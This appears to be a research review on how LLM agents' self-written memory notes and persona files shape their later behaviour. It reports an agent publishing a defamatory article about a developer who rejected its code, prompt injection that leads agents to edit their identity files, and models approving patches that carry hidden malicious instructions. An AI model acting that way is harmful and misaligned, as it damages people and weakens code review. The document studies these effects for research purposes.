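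The experiment still shows that stored notes can outweigh the self-description in an agent's current context. With the careful description restored, the judge's score for how well the advice matched that description was 3.6, compared with 7.0 in the other three conditions. These numbers are rough because the experiment used only five tasks and one model. The first two rows also show that a self-description can strongly affect an agent's advice, but any instruction to be decisive might have had the same effect.

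### Swapping memories between agents

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) used notes that agents had written themselves and measured the agents' later behavior. Fifty agents running on Qwen3.5-122B talked to each other on simulated social media. Each agent's system prompt gave it a fixed persona from an existing collection. Each agent also had a memory, where it chose what to record about its experiences and impressions.

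The team saved copies of the agents at intervals, gave some copies another agent's persona or memory, and tested the copies outside the simulation. Across 20 pairs of agents, a new persona moved an agent's measured behavior about 60% of the way toward that of the agent whose persona it received, and a new memory moved it slightly farther. When the team restarted an agent inside the running simulation with everything another agent had accumulated, it behaved like that other agent from its next turn on.

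This is the best evidence so far that an agent's stored notes change its later behavior, because the model and the persona stayed the same while the memory changed. The two effects also add up to more than 100%, which suggests that personas and memories carry some of the same information. An agent that plays a shy character will probably write a shy character's notes, and a second agent that reads them can pick up the character from the notes alone.

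But besides self-descriptions, the notes record whom an agent has met and what they talked about. An agent that receives someone else's notes may simply carry on that agent's conversations, which would make the two behave alike even if the notes had no effect on how it saw itself. The swap also doesn't show whether authorship matters. The notes worked when a different agent had written them, but every agent ran on the same model and received the notes as its own memory.

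An agent's memories don't always preserve its persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reconstructs a failure in a long-running agent based on Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers sent the persona prompt either on every turn or only on the session's first turn, and ran 1 to 15 automated check-ins before a person spoke to the agent. They write that the persona "evaporates" while the memory of having been that persona remains. Some replies amounted to "I'm Claude". The agent's most recent turns were all answers to automated check-ins, which may also have contributed to the change.

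No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of a self-description that the agent wrote. Researchers could do this by adapting Alisch and colleagues' method. They would swap only the sentences in which an agent describes its own character, leave its record of people and events unchanged, and repeat the swap with a label crediting the sentences to another agent.

### OpenClaw's identity files

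Some agents in everyday use already reread text about themselves that they can edit. The best-documented example is OpenClaw, an agent system with a persona file called SOUL.md. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends filling the file with tone, opinions, humor and boundaries, and advises against turning it into a life story. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a second file, IDENTITY.md, holds the agent's name and self-description and is created by a setup routine on the first run.

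These files address the agent as "you". *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reproduces one modeled on OpenClaw's, under the heading "Who You Are". It tells the agent that it wakes up fresh each session and that the files are its memory, and it ends with an instruction not to change the file. If an agent is allowed to edit such a file, the lines it adds appear under the same heading as its operator's, with nothing to mark who wrote them. Some lines may even originate with outsiders, who can plant instructions in a web page or message that lead an agent to edit the file, as *Autoreflection* (2026) points out.

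An agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking a software developer named Shambaugh after he rejected code it had submitted to a widely used Python library. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment.

The operator says that he neither asked for the article nor read it before it appeared, and that his messages to the agent were mostly short questions such as "What code did you fix?" He also published the agent's SOUL.md. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*, Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary the file looked.

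The Decoder nevertheless attributes the agent's aggression to the file. That is possible, but no one has reported giving the same agent the same rejection with a different file, or with none. The published text also doesn't show which lines the operator wrote and which, if any, the agent added. Without a dated history of the edits, the case is weak evidence about how an agent responds to its own self-description.

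*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) studied thirteen OpenClaw agents, none of which could write to its own SOUL.md. The researchers cite Shambaugh's case and say they wanted to prevent "personality drift". The restriction made it easier to compare the personalities they had assigned, but the study couldn't test whether agents drift when they edit the file themselves.

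### Lines that build on earlier lines

A developer's blog post, *Soul Files* (2026), describes agents that add a line about what they are "becoming" to a file about themselves. One called itself, in turn, "the code phenomenologist", "the deletion phenomenologist", "the constraint phenomenologist" and "the self-aware phenomenologist". The developer writes that no human planned this sequence and that it emerged from the agent's conversations with other agents.

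The wording also suggests that the file itself influenced the entries. Two of them explicitly start from the previous one, with phrases such as "From code phenomenologist to", so the agent had evidently read its last line and written a variation on it. Lines that all begin with "Becoming:" also serve as examples, which could produce a steady progression in the file even if the agent's behavior didn't change. Hiding the earlier lines from some agents would show how much of the progression depends on them.

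### Memory files in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents based on models from different companies work on shared goals, such as organizing a park cleanup or selling merchandise. According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, it has run every weekday since April 1, 2025. Each agent has its own computer, and they talk in a group chat. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents also have memory files.

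One stored memory that AI Digest has published is mostly a project report. It lists a software package as complete, with 41 tests passing, and records which parts another agent, Kimi K2.6, had contributed. Such notes contain little about character or values, but they do include claims about the agents' own history. An agent in a later session may have to accept without checking that the package is complete.

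In one period, the agents worked on improving their own memory systems. DeepSeek-V3.2 built safeguards against confusing dates, which AI Digest attributes to the agent's own failures on day 416 of the project. Claude Opus 4.7 stored 23 items with tests to check that it could retrieve them, and the tests caught real defects. DeepSeek's record of past mistakes seems to have led it to take a precaution rather than repeat them. But the Village had no second copy of DeepSeek without that record, so it is unclear whether the agent would have built the safeguards anyway, or whether it confused fewer dates afterward.

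## What the experiments predict for an agent rereading its self-description

An agent might end a session by saving the note "I am cautious and ask before I delete files", which software then loads into every later session. The agent might then more often ask before deleting files, call itself cautious or write notes about its caution, or it might do none of these. Researchers haven't isolated the effect of such a note, so predictions have to come from experiments on other text, such as wrong totals, code and opinions.

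### What each experiment varied

The main evidence comes from four experiments: Sinha and colleagues' on a running sum, Tsui's on planted errors, Khullar and colleagues' on code ratings, and Kumaran and colleagues' on latitude questions. The table compares them with four others.

| Task | Held fixed | Varied | Result | Effect of thinking or longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | Length of the history, placement in assistant turns | Share of wrong totals | More wrong totals led to more new errors | Qwen3's thinking mode removed the effect |
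| Planted errors in math | The error | Placement, along with a turn boundary | Models corrected fewer errors in their own turn | Reasoning models had little or no gap |
| Code ratings | The patch | Origin, placement and, in user messages only, label | Ratings rose mainly for a model's own patches in its own turn | No consistent effect |
| City latitudes | The question and the advice | Visibility of the first answer and, in one control, label | Models kept visible answers more often, but the label "another model" removed this bias | o1-preview was still biased |
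| Moral dilemmas | The planted answer | Label | GPT-4o mostly adopted answers labeled as its own, while GPT-5.4 hardly distinguished between labels | Unknown |
| Essays about Putin | The side the essay took | Origin and placement together | Ratings moved toward the essay whether the model or the user supplied it | Unknown |
| Choosing between unlabeled answers | Quality, as far as the controls allowed | Origin | Most of the apparent self-preference disappeared | Mixed |
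| Swapped agent memories | Model and persona | Content of the notes | Behavior moved toward that of the notes' author | Unknown |

None of these experiments tested every combination of origin, placement and label. The swapped memories are closest to the case of the cautious agent, but they included records of people and events as well as self-descriptions.

### Why a label mattered for latitudes but not for code

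Models stopped favoring a visible answer to a latitude question when it was credited to another model, but labels saying who wrote the code barely changed code ratings. Khullar and colleagues also tried phrases such as "judge this fairly", which had only minor effects. But in one of their settings, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code when the context implied that the model had written the patch itself.

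A label may be able to cancel a bias caused by placement without being able to create one. In the latitude task, the answer presumably stayed in the assistant turn, so the label contradicted the placement. In code review, the labeled patches were in user messages, where there was no leniency for a label to remove.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a label alone made GPT-4o adopt moral judgments it hadn't favored. A model can check a patch for faults, but one that is unsure of a latitude has little to go on except the source of the answer, and this difference probably matters too. Under Bayes' rule, likewise, a source changes the conclusion most when the reasoner has little evidence of its own. The latitude label also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which could explain part of its effect.

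An agent usually can't see the sessions that would confirm or refute a self-description such as "I am cautious." This makes the self-description more like a latitude than a code patch, so a label should have more influence on it than on code.

### Why thinking helped with sums but not with ratings

Qwen3's thinking mode removed the effect of earlier errors in the running sum, but Claude Sonnet 4 remained lenient toward its own code no matter how long it reasoned. Averaged over all advice, o1-preview changed 42.6% of its latitude answers when those answers were hidden and 18.1% when they were visible.

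One of Sinha and colleagues' explanations is that software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. But Khullar and colleagues report that models that had reasoned before writing were still biased when they rated the result, even though the earlier reasoning was no longer in the context.

A more important difference is that a model can compute a sum without using its earlier totals, because the dictionary and all the words are in the context. A model that rates a patch can't ignore the patch, and it may misread the problem in the same way as when it wrote the code.

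Tsui's results for a small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning texts support the same conclusion. Its blind spot was under 1% on harder math problems and 13% on word problems, but 49% on trivial questions. Perhaps this is because a long solution has steps the model can recheck, while "The answer is 3" looks complete.

Thinking should therefore help with stored claims that the agent can check. If a note contains the claim that 41 tests pass, the agent can run the tests. It can't check "I am cautious" by thinking more, and it might use that note as a premise in its reasoning. With logs of earlier sessions, it could count how often it had asked before deleting a file. Access to such logs may matter more for self-descriptions than thinking mode does.

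### What each explanation predicts for a stored note

The model writes its own stored self-description, but the text usually appears outside the assistant turn, often with a label such as "your notes". The explanations for self-conditioning make different predictions about this combination.

If models mainly continue patterns, the number of notes should matter more than who wrote them. Twenty notes that begin "I am careful" would make a similar twenty-first note likely, and another agent's notes in the same format should have the same effect. A single profile that the agent rewrites should have a weaker effect than a growing list because it provides fewer examples. Because the examples are notes, they should affect the agent's next note more than its handling of files.

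If models favor text in a familiar style, an agent should accept its own note more readily than an equivalent note by another model. Changing the note's label shouldn't matter, but paraphrasing the note or replacing the model should weaken this preference. Familiarity can't explain everything, since Khullar and colleagues found that models sometimes underrated the risk of computer actions that appeared in their own turn but that they hadn't generated.

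Familiarity can have an effect even if the model doesn't recognize the note as its own. Recognition may be unreliable after a gap. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were nearly perfect at telling their own items from outside ones within a single trial. After a delay, they did better on outside items than on their own. A note comes back in a later session without the conversation that produced it, so the model would have to rely on the note's style or label to recognize it.

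If the placement explanation is right, an agent may correct a note more easily when it is loaded as outside text than when the same sentence is in an assistant turn. In Tsui's test, when an error was in the user's message, models used words such as "Wait" and "However" 179.5% more often on word problems and 73.6% more often on harder math problems. Chen, Su and colleagues found that models were more likely to reject a false claim when it was repeated outside their reasoning, including in a memory block.

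Moving a note into a user message can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Small models still missed most of their own uncorrected errors when Tsui moved those errors into user messages. An agent that misjudged its own caution when it wrote a note about itself may misjudge it again when it reads the note.

Some positions outside the assistant's turns also carry authority. A line in the system prompt under the heading "Who You Are" looks like an instruction, and a model trained to follow instructions may act on it without checking. The same line should be easier for the agent to correct if it arrives as a tool result. A simple test would move the line from the system prompt to a tool result and keep its wording and label the same.

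The latitude and moral-judgment results suggest that a label like "your notes" would make an agent more committed to what it reads. But an experiment with outdated notes suggests that the word "notes" can also make a model more skeptical.

### Outdated notes and current information

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one scenario, a stored note put a meeting in Room A, while a current calendar entry in the prompt put it in Room B. Without the note, the models made the right choice in at least 98% of such scenarios. With a plain outdated note, the smallest model followed the note 19% of the time and the others practically never did.

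The team then varied four features of the note in all 16 combinations. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the rate at which a model followed the outdated note.

| Change to the note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "notes" label | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Date newer than the current entry | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
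| Placed first instead of last | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A date just one day newer was enough to produce the jump, and restoring the label removed it. The larger models could read the dates correctly, so they apparently followed the note because they took its newer date as a reason to trust it, not because they had missed the date.

The label made all four models more careful, whereas the latitude task suggests that "your notes" would make them less careful. "Notes" describes the kind of text and "your" identifies its author, so the two words may have opposite effects. Hu and Ramachandran's models hadn't written the notes, and the label didn't attribute the notes to them. Comparing "notes", "your notes" and "another agent's notes" would separate the effects.

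A self-description also rarely has anything like a calendar entry to contradict it. When the outdated note was the only information available, the models followed it 92 to 100% of the time. Relying on the only available source is sensible, but an old self-description could therefore go unchallenged for a long time. If an agent copies its profile into a newly dated file each session, the profile will also look current even when the observations behind it are old.

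Telling the models where notes came from and how old they were improved accuracy in all four, especially the larger two. Having software settle the conflict before the model answered brought all four close to perfect accuracy. This would be harder for a self-description such as "I am cautious", because the software would first need to measure how cautious the agent currently is.

### Counting one observation several times

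An agent can become too sure of a trait by treating an old observation as new. Suppose it considers itself equally likely to be cautious or not, and then asks permission before it deletes a file. If a cautious agent is three times as likely to ask, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × P(asks | cautious) / P(asks | not cautious) = 1 × 3

The agent asks permission once and puts the odds that it is cautious at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. It saves a note about its caution, and in the next session it starts from 3 to 1 and counts the same request as new evidence, which raises the odds to 9 to 1. After four sessions, counting the first, the odds are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1, and the agent is about 99% sure that it is cautious on the basis of a single request.

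This mistake would be easier to avoid if each note recorded the event and its date, not just the conclusion. *Synergy* (2026) describes an agent system that stores memories about the agent separately from records of its experience. If each statement about the agent linked to the experiences behind it, the agent could tell in a later session that four notes came from one event.

No one has shown that agents count evidence in this way when they reread notes. The closest evidence comes from the latitude task, where showing Gemma 3 12B its own answer raised its confidence by more than one round of double counting would. Kumaran and colleagues found the same kind of boost on four-option factual questions, and a statistical model fitted to those answers also predicted Gemma's behavior on math problems. But the visible answers in these tests were in assistant turns, so the placement explanation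 predicts a smaller boost from a memory file.

Self-descriptions also differ from latitudes because reading one can make it true. A model's answer doesn't change where a city is, but an agent may ask before deleting a file because its notes call it cautious. Asking gives the agent a second, real observation of its caution. This is good evidence of how the agent behaves with the note in its context, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave without the note.

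### A simple model of repeated notes

A small calculation can show how long an accidental first note might matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Suppose an agent adds one note per session and rereads all its earlier notes. The chance that the next note mentions a certain trait is

p = (1 − w)b + wf

Here b is the model's trained tendency, the chance that it would mention the trait with no notes to read. The variable f is the share of past notes that mention the trait, and w is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the agent gives its past notes.

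If b = 0.1, w = 0.8 and the first note mentions the trait, the chance that the second note does too is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1, or 82%. The table shows the expected share of notes that mention the trait as the file grows.

| Notes in the file | w = 0.3 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% |
| 100 | 14% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 34% |

The share returns toward b because, while f is above b, the next note is less likely to mention the trait than the average past note. The return is slow because each new note is a smaller part of a longer file. With n notes in the file, adding another changes the expected excess over b as follows:

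new excess = old excess × (n + w) / (n + 1)

As n grows, this factor gets closer to 1. Halving the excess takes roughly 2.7 times as many notes with w = 0.3 and about 32 times as many with w = 0.8.

When w = 1, the factor is exactly 1 and the trained tendency has no influence. If the first note mentions the trait, every later note will too. If the agent starts with one note that mentions the trait and one that doesn't, the share of notes mentioning it moves around at first and then settles. It is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, as in Pólya's urn, and the first few notes largely determine where.

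Individual agents also vary widely around the averages. With w = 0.8, the share after 100 notes has a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points, compared with 5 if each note were independent. Two copies of the same agent could easily end up with very different files. Someone who read only one file couldn't tell whether a common trait in it came from training or from chance early on.

The prediction also depends on which notes the software loads. If the agent reread only its latest note, the excess would shrink by 20% with each new note at w = 0.8. After ten notes, the chance that the next one mentions the trait would be about 20%, compared with 58% for an agent that rereads them all. A length limit therefore reduces the influence of old notes if the software drops the oldest first. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of its notes, so if an agent added new notes at the end, the limit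 would preserve the old ones.

w is probably not one fixed number. If models continue patterns, w should rise as similar notes accumulate, and it may also depend on the label and where the notes are placed. Researchers could estimate it much as Sinha and colleagues measured the effect of errors. They would give each copy of an agent a file with a different share of notes that mention the trait, and record how often the next note mentions it. In this model, w is the slope of the line through the results. Measuring actions instead of notes would give a second slope, which could be much smaller.

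### Forces against drift

The trained tendency b represents the character a model acquires in training. Ng and colleagues' desert simulation hints that this character can pull an agent away from an assigned profile. In one run with the lowest water cost, the seven agents with ruthless profiles ended with nine more moral boundaries in total than they started with, while the four with the most helpful profiles ended with three more.

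This is weak evidence, because the count includes boundaries unrelated to protecting others. Two of the ruthless agents survived to the end and none of the most helpful ones did, so the ruthless group may also have had more time to make revisions. In the matching runs with higher water costs, the ruthless agents added one boundary in one run and none in the other. Ng and colleagues say that they would need to run the same simulation without assigned personas to separate the effect of training from other effects.

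A pull toward trained character prevents drift only if the operator wants that character. If the operator has given the agent a ruthless persona, perhaps for a game, the same pull causes drift away from that persona.

Agents also have fewer chances to drift if they revise their profiles less often. Ng and colleagues varied how much an agent had to store before the software offered it a revision. Over 40 steps, the 25 agents made five revisions at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest. The team ran each threshold only once. Less frequent revision also leaves fewer chances to correct a mistaken profile.

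Corrections from outside are another force against drift. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes drift within a conversation as

D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

D is the difference between a model's behavior and that of a reference model at turn t. The term g is systematic bias, η is bounded random variation, and δ is the effect of corrections such as reminders. In the paper's experiments, D fluctuated around a bounded level instead of growing indefinitely. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because D stays bounded only if g becomes negative when D is large or if the reminders are strong enough.

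A model's original instructions often stay in its context during a conversation, where they can counteract drift. An agent that overwrites its own profile loses those instructions unless the software keeps a copy. Ng and colleagues' software kept showing agents their original profiles, which may have limited their drift.

Restoring the original profile may not be enough if other notes have accumulated. After Tallam restored it, the agent's advice remained more decisive than at the start, though its memories of impatient users may explain that. In the note model, replacing the first note before the agent writes a second removes all of that note's influence, but replacing one note out of 100 changes f by only one percentage point. Corrections should therefore work best when made early, and a late correction may have to cover the whole file.

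### When the note is accurate

Consistency is sometimes useful even when the original choice was arbitrary. Kumaran and colleagues cite a proposal from research on human perception that people commit to a choice partly because it saves effort and simplifies planning. An agent that has renamed half the files in a folder should usually keep to the naming scheme in its notes, even if another scheme would have been just as good.

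An agent should also weight its notes heavily when they contain evidence that is no longer in its context. For example, a note recording that the agent asked before 38 of 40 deletions summarizes sessions the agent can't otherwise see.

The weight w that preserves an accidental first note also preserves an accurate one, so lowering it for every note would discard useful information. Ideally, w would depend on the evidence behind each note. A count of 40 deletions should get more weight than "I am cautious", though both lose much of their value when a different model takes over the agent.
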